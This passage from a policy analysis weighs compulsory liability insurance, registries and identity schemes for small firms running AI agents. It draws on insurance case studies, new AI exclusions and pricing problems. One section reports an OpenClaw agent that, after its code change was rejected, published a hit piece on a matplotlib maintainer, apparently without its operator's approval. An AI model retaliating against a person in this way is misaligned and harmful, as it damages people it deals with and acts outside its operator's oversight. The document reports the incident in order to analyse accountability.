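Leaking underground fuel tanks at gas stations pose a similar problem. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther explain that fines after a leak don't deter small owners, who can declare bankruptcy. Safety rules don't work well either, because regulators lack the staff to inspect every station, and owners know it. Compulsory insurance could do better because an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge more for a tank that is likely to leak.

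Yin and Kunreuther tested this with Matthew White in a separate study the same year. American tank owners have to show that they can pay for leaks, and many states had made this easy by setting up public funds that covered cleanups without charging more for riskier tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s and left owners to buy private insurance, while neighboring Illinois kept its fund. The three economists used 14 years of records on individual stations and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. They estimated that it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, avoiding more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Much of the improvement came from owners who closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked.

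This is good evidence for premiums that reflect risk. It is weaker evidence that insurance is better than none, because owners in both states were covered for leaks. Michigan replaced a fund that gave owners no reason to be careful with insurance that did. A compulsory scheme for AI agents that charged everyone $97.50 would be more like the fund Michigan abandoned.

The evidence on cars suggests the opposite. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period when many states made liability insurance compulsory. Because insured and uninsured drivers also differ in other ways, Cohen and Dehejia used the new laws to isolate changes in how many drivers had insurance. They found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths, which they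 attribute to moral hazard.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which accident victims claim from their own insurers and can sue the other driver only in limited cases. These laws reduced careless drivers' liability, and Cohen and Dehejia estimate that they increased traffic deaths by about 6%. This result is disputed. A 2001 study by RAND economist David Loughran found no significant effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents.

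The main result also assumes that states didn't change anything else that affects road deaths when they made insurance compulsory. Cohen and Dehejia acknowledge that insurance may have other benefits, most obviously that injured people get paid. Even so, their study is a reason not to assume that compulsory cover deters. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful because they risk their own lives, yet on this evidence insurance made some of them less careful. An owner whose agent floods the clinic next door is in no physical danger, so she lacks that reason.

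### Why the results differ

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit if governments made such insurance compulsory. He states that the company did not fund the research. He argues largely from economic theory and other people's case studies, and does not measure the effects he describes.

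Trout argues that insurance can improve matters only if people would otherwise take too little care. He calls the causes of this carelessness *distortions*. They include a lack of assets, competition that disadvantages firms that spend on safety, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence about rare disasters. Insurance also brings moral hazard, which insurers can counter by pricing each customer's risk, monitoring customers, setting conditions, and refusing to pay when customers break them. Insurance reduces harm overall if these measures increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

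Many of the Texas drillers could escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy, which was a large distortion. Insurers could check a company's finances and safety record, and the bond left the driller with something to lose. Both factors that Trout weighs therefore favored less harm. The distortion for fuel stations was a public fund that hid the cost of old tanks. Private insurers could correct it because a tank's age and construction are easy to verify. Car insurers knew a driver's past accidents but little about how he drove on an ordinary day, at least during the years that Cohen and Dehejia studied. Compulsory insurance made owning a car more expensive and gave drivers less reason to drive carefully.

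These explanations came after the results, and three cases are too few to test them. Some other difference between oil wells and cars might explain the results just as well. But the pattern agrees with Shavell's theory, which predates all of the studies. It suggests that, for any new activity, a legislature should find out whether operators have too little to lose and whether insurers can observe their precautions.

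Trout also expects insurers to work hardest at preventing losses when a single claim could be enormous, because they can't safely wait to learn from actual losses. He sees much less scope for such prevention with small risks. He sets the threshold for catastrophic risks at $100 million, a hundred times the damage to the clinic. He recommends compulsory cover for a few leading AI developers rather than for everyone who uses an agent.

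The landscaper's $130 premium leaves $30 for the insurer's costs and profit. At $40 an hour, that pays for 45 minutes of an employee's time, which isn't enough to visit her office even once. An oil company's insurer can afford to send an engineer, but the insurer of a small firm's agent would need evidence that costs almost nothing to collect, such as a log that the bank or the sprinkler company sends automatically.

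Some of Trout's examples involve companies that monitor each other. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an industry body to inspect plants and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. A company has to belong to the inspection body to buy the insurance, and inspection results affect premiums. Trout thinks mutuals are especially good at controlling moral hazard. He concedes that the plant already had liability insurance at the time of the accident, so insurance alone evidently wasn't enough. Thousands of small firms that have never met probably can't police each other the way a few dozen operators can when they fear that one accident will ruin them all.

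Trout also warns that insurers sometimes help customers avoid liability without making anyone safer, such as by encouraging them to tick boxes or hide information. Conditional strict liability would give insurers a strong reason to do this, because an operator's insurer would usually owe nothing if a court accepted an approval as genuine. The insurer would profit from a convincing approval even if it did nothing to prevent errors. An insurer might therefore send customers a form to sign and a script for what to say about it.

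Trout argues that insurance works best alongside liability that doesn't depend on fault, partly because such rules leave less room for this. Under strict liability for everything, or doubled damages for unsupervised actions, the insurer still pays for the errors an approver misses, so it has a reason to find out which approvers are paying attention.

### What a local agent most resembles

A small firm that runs a local agent, like a small oil driller, can cause far more harm than it can pay for, and it knows this or could work it out. That is the strongest argument for making it insure. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. It also notes that some people who misuse AI may be unable to pay for the harm, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to build a weapon. Insurers don't cover harm that customers cause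 on purpose, so the argument for compulsory cover is limited to accidents.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, would make insurance compulsory only where an activity might cause serious damage and bankrupt whoever is liable. Their example of an ordinary AI risk is a restaurant robot that drops a tray. The owner can pay for a ruined carpet himself, and if the robot burns a customer, the damages may be large enough that he wants insurance even without a legal duty to buy it. By their test, an agent that can only send invoices for a few hundred dollars should not need a policy, while one that controls water valves or can empty a bank account might. They also warn that European definitions of AI are so broad that a duty to insure based on them would apply to a great many people. It would be better to base the duty on what an agent has permission to do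 than on the fact that it uses AI.

The other half of Trout's comparison is less encouraging, because a local agent runs on a private computer and there is little evidence of whether its owner is paying attention. In that respect the owner is like a driver on an ordinary day. Car insurers have partly solved this problem, and Weil and colleagues mention that they commonly offer discounts for safe driving. Insurers can also use a driver's crashes as evidence. But the flood that the landscaper's agent might cause is a 1-in-10,000 event, so she would be almost equally likely to go ten years without a claim whether she approved every command or none.

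An insurer could verify some of an owner's precautions, such as a spending limit at the bank, a list of valves that the agent can't open, or an approval step that runs on someone else's server. Compulsory insurance would probably strengthen these precautions, and it would discourage firms from running agents whose benefits don't cover the premium. It would do much less to make the owner read approval requests carefully. If the insurer gives a discount for the approval step alone, she has a reason to keep it switched on but no extra reason to read what it shows her.

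## Will insurers cover unsupervised agents, and charge less for sign-off?

At the end of 2026, a small American firm can probably buy insurance for an agent that acts without human approval, although the firm's ordinary liability policy may exclude the risk. It is less clear whether any insurer would lower the premium if a person approved the agent's actions. At least one insurer considers an agent's autonomy when assessing customers, but no discount for sign-off appears in published accounts of its policy.

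### Ordinary policies and the new exclusions

Many small US firms have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage the business causes to others, and some other wrongs such as defamation. Insurers wrote most of the wording before AI agents existed, so it usually neither includes nor excludes harm by AI. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, reached a similar figure in a July 2026 report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) adds that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI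 insurance.

Silent cover is bad for deterrence. If the landscaper's existing policy would pay for the flooded clinic, she is insured against a risk that her premium doesn't reflect.

Insurers have started to remove this cover. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

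- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits this definition even if it is only used to open a valve. The landscaper's policy would probably not pay the clinic with CG 40 47 attached, but it still could with CG 40 48. The bakery would be unlikely to be paid under either form, because general liability insurance rarely covers purely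 financial loss.

Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies that applies to any use of AI by anyone. The AI Central newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Verisk is considering another optional exclusion for AI agents.

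It isn't known how many policies now contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he runs Testudo, a startup that sells the cover insurers' customers would then need. Customers may resist the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will recommend that clients buy cover elsewhere.

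Even a policy without an exclusion may not pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a British law firm that represents policyholders, explains that a company's cyber insurance won't automatically cover its liability if its agent attacks someone else. Professional liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. A careful operator who was strictly liable could therefore owe damages the policy doesn't cover. Many policies also exclude intentional harm, and courts haven't yet decided whether an agent's seemingly deliberate attack counts as intended by its operator.

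The payout can also depend on how the insurer counts the losses. Suppose the landscaper's agent wrongly debits 300 customers $400 each, and her policy has a $1,000 deductible. If the debits count as one event, the insurer pays $119,000. If they count as 300 events, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

### Policies written for AI

The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. HSB, a Munich Re company, launched a policy for small and medium businesses in March 2026. In one of HSB's example claims, an AI-run heating and cooling system creates a slip hazard, a case similar to the landscaper's sprinklers. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a customer's AI model for weaknesses before covering it, and refuses anything related to medical diagnosis, Newsmax reports. Corgi sells AI cover as optional additions to technology companies' professional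 liability policies (Corgi, 2026).

Some of these insurers may be less willing to cover local agents. Testudo covers companies that use AI systems supplied by others, but it does not cover developers and vendors that modify a general-purpose model to build a specific system. A logistics company that adapts a downloaded model for its own use might count as a developer and be refused cover.

The AI insurance shortage reported in the press mostly concerns much larger companies. Lewin-Smith says the leading developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, while the landscaper needs $1 million. Cowbell (2026) offered larger businesses a cyber policy that covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million, even before it offered its policy for small firms.

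Cowbell's policy is the closest match for the landscaper. It will be available from 1 January 2027 to small and medium US businesses whose AI agents act for them, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting "without required approval", or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. It may pay for the firm's own financial losses and for claims by others over injury or property damage caused by an autonomous digital action. That description fits the flooded clinic. It is less clear whether the policy would cover the bakery's three days of closure, because the announced list of third-party claims doesn't mention purely financial loss. But in one of Cowbell's examples, clients sue over tax penalties after a bookkeeping agent files wrong returns.

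### Does any insurer reward human approval?

Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell assesses applicants partly on "observability, autonomy and governance". It considers how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls apply to them. An underwriter assessing an agent's authority would presumably ask whether anyone approves its payments, but neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal mentions a lower premium for approval or a requirement to keep it. The available accounts of Munich Re's, Armilla's and Testudo's policies don't mention either.

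The insurer QBE comes closer to making human oversight a condition of cover. AI Central reports that QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it complied with the act's governance rules. Those rules include human oversight for high-risk systems, so a customer without it could be refused cover for a fine. But this insurance doesn't compensate victims, and software that sends invoices probably isn't high-risk under the act.

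Insurers also have a commercial reason not to insist on sign-off. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions. A customer who buys an agent to save half an hour a day won't want a policy that makes them use that time to approve the agent's actions, and may choose an insurer that doesn't require sign-off.

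Insurance that covers missing approval could even give businesses less reason to keep an approval step. In another of Cowbell's examples, an agent that pays suppliers misreads which invoices have been approved and pays some without sign-off. One of the suppliers goes into liquidation, and some of the money is lost. That firm required approval, and its software failed. The landscaper had switched approval off, so her agent skipped no required approval, but it did produce an inaccurate debit. If the policy counts that debit as an AI Incident, she may be covered whether or not she kept the approval step.

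In the invoice example, a $2 check prevented $2.50 of harm to other people and 50 cents of losses to the firm. Over 2,500 transactions a year, the checks cost $5,000 and saved the firm $7,500, assuming it was strictly liable for all the harm and always paid. If a policy covers both kinds of loss in full, the firm saves nothing by checking unless its premium falls. The insurer would have to cut the annual premium by at least $5,000 to keep the checks worthwhile for the firm. It could afford to, since it would pay $7,500 less in claims, but only if it could tell that the checks were real.

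A deductible would help more here than it did with the sprinklers, where losses were rare and huge. Each payment error costs strangers $5,000. With a $5,000 deductible, the firm would pay for those errors itself, so it would still have a reason to check, while the policy would cover most of the cost of a flood.

### Why the risk is hard to price

An insurer needs to know how much sign-off reduces claims before it can offer a discount for it. It could learn this quickly for frequent errors. Suppose it covers 200 firms that each handle 2,500 transactions a year, and half of the firms check every transaction. With the error rates from the invoice example, the firms without sign-off would make about 250 harmful errors in a year, and the firms with it about 125. If most of those errors led to claims, the difference would be obvious.

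Insurers would need much longer to learn from claims whether sign-off prevents rare disasters. Suppose 10,000 customers run sprinkler agents without supervision and 10,000 approve every change. The insurer can expect one flood a year from the unsupervised group and one every two years from the supervised group. It would need about 24 years of claims to distinguish the expected gap between the groups from chance, and by then customers would be using different software.

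The existing data may be misleading. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that most information about AI harms comes from voluntary public reports, and companies have an incentive to hide their failures. Insurers may also avoid collecting incident details that people suing their customers could obtain.

Trout is more optimistic in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power once was because people can test a live AI system cheaply. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one every 20,000 years. However, nuclear insurers had a small number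 of plants to study, and each changed slowly.

A liability policy usually lasts a year, but the landscaper can replace her model in an afternoon, and Armilla's test would cover only the model she had when she applied. Hosted models change too, but an insurer can test a new version once for all the customers who use it. Owners of downloaded models may each have a different version, some with the safeguards removed. A policy could name the permitted model, and a digital fingerprint of the file could later show whether she had kept to it. The fingerprint wouldn't show her approval settings, though.

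The hardest problem is that many customers may suffer the same failure at once. Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 firms $130 a year each to cover the sprinkler flood. It collects $1.3 million and expects one $1 million claim a year. If the floods are independent, a year with more than five should occur less than once in a thousand years.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms run the same downloaded model, and a hidden flaw could make it open every valve on the same night. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, each firm still causes $100 of expected harm annually, but the insurer would owe $10 billion if it happened.

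AI Central reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich believes insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. He worries more about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Downloaded models may be slightly safer in one respect, because owners set them up differently and update them at different times, so a bad update won't reach everyone on the same day. But a hosting company can withdraw a faulty model as soon as someone finds the flaw, while copies on private machines may keep running for years.

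### Could insurers do the regulator's work?

Some legal scholars think insurers could make AI safer despite these difficulties. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that in some areas private insurers are better than governments at gathering the information needed to set safety standards. The law can then be as simple as strict liability, with the insurer working out which precautions are worth taking. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their article, adds that government regulators aren't paid for performance.

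Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, applies this argument to AI. She considers strict liability the best way to get businesses to buy insurance, after which insurers could demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. She doesn't support a comprehensive duty to insure, because she expects most businesses with a significant effect on the public to insure themselves anyway. That may be true of large companies, but on Shavell's analysis the firms with the fewest assets to lose won't. Lior also expected insurers to adapt their existing policies instead of creating special ones for AI. The exclusions and Cowbell's separate policy suggest that the market is moving at least partly towards special policies.

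Trout cites workers' compensation as a historical success. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though factories were also changing in other ways, so insurers can't be credited with the whole decline. The example is still encouraging because it involved many ordinary employers, not just a few large ones. However, an inspector who can see that a saw has no guard can't see whether an owner reads payments before approving them.

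The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are skeptical. Trout cites their work for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with each other, or underpriced coverage to win customers. In the skeptics' view, an insurer's safety conditions mostly offset the way insurance itself weakens people's incentives to be careful.

Schwarcz and Wolff draw their evidence from cyber insurance. In 2002 California became the first US state to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began selling policies to pay for them. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped this market would improve security generally, because insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and companies would adopt them to get cheaper cover.

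Cyber insurers helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but did little to prevent attacks, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. They relied on long questionnaires, from which they could learn whether a company used encryption but not whether it used it well. Most insurers set prices by revenue and industry, so companies got no discount for better security. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

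A questionnaire about sign-off would have the same weakness. The landscaper could truthfully write that she approves every payment, then turn approvals off a month later.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through arrangements with cloud providers. They have also agreed to require certain protections, including multi-factor authentication, where a user confirms a login in a second way, often on a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' earlier caution with making this a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes demand it, but say insurers struggle to make sure customers keep it working.

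These improvements would help less with local agents, since a cloud provider can't report on a model that runs on an office computer. Cowbell's connections have a similar limit, because they link to tools such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, which usually run on their providers' servers. For local agents, the older experience with questionnaires is probably the better guide, except where the approval step runs on someone else's server.

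Even crude premiums can restrain how much companies use AI, as Trout also argues, but only if the premium depends on AI use. If the insurer sets the premium by revenue and industry alone, the landscaper pays the same whether her agent handles ten transactions a day or a thousand.

If insurers don't make agents safer, compulsory insurance mainly pays victims, some of whom already have insurance. Geistfeld's argument in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) concerns strict liability for companies that distribute AI, but it also applies to operators. The clinic probably insures its scanners, so making the landscaper insure them too means paying for overlapping cover. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off unless it reduces accidents enough to justify the extra cost. The argument is weaker for uninsured victims.

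### If nobody sells the cover

A legislature that requires insurance for any agent that can move money or control equipment must also specify what the policy has to cover. If insurers may exclude unsupervised actions, an operator can satisfy the law with a policy that pays nothing to someone harmed by such an action. If the law forbids that exclusion, some insurers will stop selling the coverage.

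If all insurers stop covering AI agents, the duty to insure becomes a ban. Something similar happened after the attacks of September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout recounts how insurers then restricted terrorism cover or left the market. Banks often required that cover before they would lend, so major construction projects and commercial aviation came to a halt until the government stepped in. A duty to insure AI agents would likewise let insurers halt the landscaper's use of an agent at her next renewal, without any vote by a legislature. Owners who obeyed the law would switch their agents off, while others might carry on without insurance.

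People who want to preserve human work might welcome a ban confined to unsupervised agents, but the insurance market might not produce one. Insurers could refuse to cover downloaded models because they are hard to inspect, while covering unsupervised agents that run on hosted models. A legislature that wants to ban unsupervised payments would do better to ban them openly than to rely on insurers.

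The government could instead pay for losses above a certain amount, an arrangement known as a *backstop*. Hindustan Times reports that some in the industry already want one for AI. Cyber insurers have asked for one at various times, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain that it has been hard to settle which losses count as catastrophic and what insurers should do in return. Without a backstop, many cyber insurers exclude some catastrophic attacks and limit how much cover they sell.

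A free backstop would also remove most of the price signal. In the example of the shared flaw, suppose insurers pay the first $50 million and the state pays the rest. Each firm still causes $100 of expected harm a year, but insurers cover only 50 cents of it. The landscaper's premium would then barely reflect the risk, much as Illinois station owners didn't pay more for an old fuel tank. The state could avoid this by charging each firm the other $99.50, but it would have to estimate the same risk that insurers found too hard to price.

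Trout also suggests that, if the market fails, the government could more or less force insurers to offer cover through a jointly owned company. US states similarly make car insurers share the drivers no insurer wants, or contribute to a common pool, so that everyone who must buy insurance can. A pool like this would help the landscaper if her problem is that one insurer considers her too risky. It wouldn't protect the insurers if one flaw affected all their customers on the same night.

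### Why the nuclear scheme fits small operators poorly

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers catastrophic liability for nuclear power. Speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 discussed it as a model for compulsory AI insurance (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). They noted that this insurance would be difficult to price because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses.

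Under the act, the operator of a large reactor must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. The law caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond the cap. Some of the private cover comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a company through which insurers jointly underwrite the risk.

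The arrangement depends on a small number of wealthy operators. The government licenses every reactor, so it knows whom to charge after an accident, and the companies can afford to contribute. A similar scheme might work for the few companies that train the most advanced AI models, and Trout would make insurance compulsory for roughly that group.

It would work badly for small operators of local agents, partly because there is no list of them to charge. Also, if 10,000 insured firms each caused a $1 million flood through the same flaw, dividing the $10 billion equally among them would cost each firm $1 million, the same amount the landscaper couldn't pay. A mutual insurer owned by those firms would have the same problem, because its members would all need payouts at the same time they had to fund them.

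## Can operators be found and made to insure, and who pays if not?

Before an operator pays for harm, the victim has to notice it, learn that an agent caused it, find out who runs the agent, prove that the agent's action led to the loss, and collect the money. The chance of payment, q, is therefore the product of the chances of completing each of these five steps, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

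In the invoice example, the firm keeps its $2 check only if q is at least 0.8 under strict liability for everything, 0.4 under conditional strict liability, or about 0.27 under doubled damages. If the five steps are equally likely to succeed, those thresholds require success rates of about 96%, 83% and 77% per step. At 70% per step, q is 0.17 and the firm drops the check under all three rules.

Some steps are much harder than others. The chances in this table are invented but plausible.

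| Step | Wrong debit from the bakery's account | Agent overloads an online shop for a day | Agent attacks someone from its own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the harm | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Victim learns that an agent did it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Victim traces the operator | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Victim proves causation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Victim collects the money | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
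| Chance of payment (q) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The bakery can identify the landscaping firm from its bank statement. It still has to learn that software made the debit, because a stricter rule for agents doesn't help a victim who blames a bookkeeper's mistake. The online shop may see only a flood of visits from an unfamiliar address. With the error rates and losses of the invoice example, sign-off would be worth 76 cents to the shop's attacker under conditional strict liability, and 25 cents to the operator in the last column.

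Improving only one step would not raise q to the threshold for conditional strict liability. If a registry of agents raised the chance of tracing the operator in the last column from 0.2 to 0.9, q would rise to about 0.23. If compulsory insurance also raised the chance of collecting from 0.5 to 0.95, q would reach 0.43, just above the threshold. Insurance without the registry would leave q at about 0.1.

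Operators can also lower q themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that everyone who makes or uses an AI system risks liability and so would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Stricter liability strengthens that preference. Someone whose agent only writes posts and code can conceal their identity with a new email address, but the landscaper can't do the same because her customers need to know whom they are paying.

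### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. It did so on the code-sharing site GitHub, in response to a task labeled as a good first issue, according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent published a 1,100-word post attacking Shambaugh and linked to it in the discussion.

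The first two steps were easy for Shambaugh. He saw the link, and he had already recognized the author as an agent because he had been experimenting with such software himself. Then he got stuck and asked the public for forensic tools, and a reader showed him how to extract the account's activity. He reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This suggested that no person was typing, but it didn't reveal who owned the agent.

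About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh gives no evidence that any of the models was open-weight. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

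If the operator's statement is true, that five-word instruction removed sign-off. Shambaugh can't verify it. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

Shambaugh may have had a defamation claim. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, cites the incident as an example of how agents can expose the people responsible for them to such claims. In the United States, he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, though courts in many states first require some evidence that the claim is sound. If GitHub had only a throwaway email address, he would then have needed further orders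 against the email company and the model providers. His posts mention no lawsuit. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went quiet.

Even if Shambaugh had known the operator's name, conditional strict liability might not have helped him much. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern, so he would probably have had to prove negligence. The operator's instruction to the agent not to ask would have been good evidence, but the operator disclosed it in an anonymous confession.

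This case was easier than many would be because the victim was an expert, the agent announced what it had done, and at least some hosting companies may have held records. An operator who ran a downloaded model at home would leave no records with a model provider. Shambaugh similarly writes that self-regulation by the big laboratories won't help with open models on personal computers. He wants rules on agent identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, which platforms would have to enforce.

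### Giving agents an identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the identification problem in two. *Thin identity* connects each of an AI system's actions to a responsible person. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward it directly. A liability rule for operators needs only thin identity.

Finding the person responsible for an agent can be difficult. In one imagined example, a homeowner lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's wifi. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that authorized the connection. Srinivasan (2026) argues that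 current liability rules assume a single agent with a developer, a deployer and a user. She wants lawmakers to require systems that can trace an action through a group of agents, and to do so before a serious accident forces courts to improvise.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognize an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A public registry would hold the matching keys and could list what each agent may do, such as making commitments of up to $10,000. A business dealing with an agent could check all this in milliseconds, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.

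They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the victim of an accident never chose to deal with the agent, deceptive agents can give a false identity, and some businesses would rather not know an agent's identity. They would require agents that take significant actions to register, and businesses and platforms to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the financial system. To protect privacy, the other party would ordinarily see only the company's identity, but investigators could find out who was behind it.

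Under a similar plan published by AI Frontiers, agent IDs would collect little data and track an agent's descendants, since software can split into versions, copy itself or merge with other agents. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration status and actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

One drawback of the A-corp is that its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, so the landscaper could put her sprinkler agent in a company with $500. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be quick to hold owners personally liable when such a company has too little money. Even then, the clinic could recover only up to the $20,000 her firm owns. A legislature could add an insurance policy number to each registry entry, so that one check would confirm both the owner and the cover. The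 A-corp also makes it normal for AI systems to run a business, which conflicts with the aim of preserving sign-off.

Under all these schemes, a certificate can prove that a registered agent is what it claims to be, but a visitor without one isn't necessarily human. A local agent can log in with its owner's password, on her computer, at her usual hours. It is already hard to tell people from software. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

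Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. That may be optimistic, because a platform that shares liability for any agent it fails to spot has a reason to check everyone.

### Checking insurance without number plates

Police can look up a car's insurance from its number plate, but AI agents have no equivalent. Someone else would have to ask the operator for proof of insurance, at a time when the operator needs something from them.

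**Business registration** is the simplest time to check for insurance. On the landscaper's annual company report, the registry could ask whether she runs an agent that can move money or control equipment and, if so, for her policy number. It could then confirm the number with the insurer. This costs little and reminds honest owners of the duty to insure, but it depends on their answers, which could soon be out of date.

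**Payment firms** have more power to enforce the duty. Banks already have to identify their customers. A bank could give software its own login, separate from the owner's, issue it only to customers with a valid policy, and disable it if the policy lapsed. The login could also carry a spending limit or require approval on the owner's phone, so the bank could check for sign-off too. The landscaper could get around this by giving the agent her own password. The insurer could refuse to cover losses if she did, but that would leave the bakery without a payout unless the insurer had to pay victims first and reclaim the money from her.

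**Platforms** can check for insurance when an agent's actions involve no payment. The company that runs the sprinkler controllers could require a policy number before it accepts commands from software, and GitHub could do the same before an agent posts. But a platform earns money from its users and bears little of the harm they do elsewhere, so it has little reason to turn away uninsured users unless the law makes it share the liability. This check would also miss an agent that opens a valve over the office network without using an outside service.

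Checking every agent this way would cost a lot relative to the harm it prevented. Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version of their scheme for high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurance checks could be limited in a similar way.

Many drivers evade compulsory insurance even though compliance is easy to check. Forty-nine US states and the District of Columbia require drivers to carry liability insurance. An estimated 15.4% of drivers had none in 2023, according to MoneyGeek's *Uninsured Motorist Statistics and Facts (2026 Update)*, which takes the figure from the Insurance Research Council, an industry body. Another 18% had too little to pay for the damage they caused. The Council's summary, *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025), puts the combined share at 33.4%, ten percentage points higher than in 2017.

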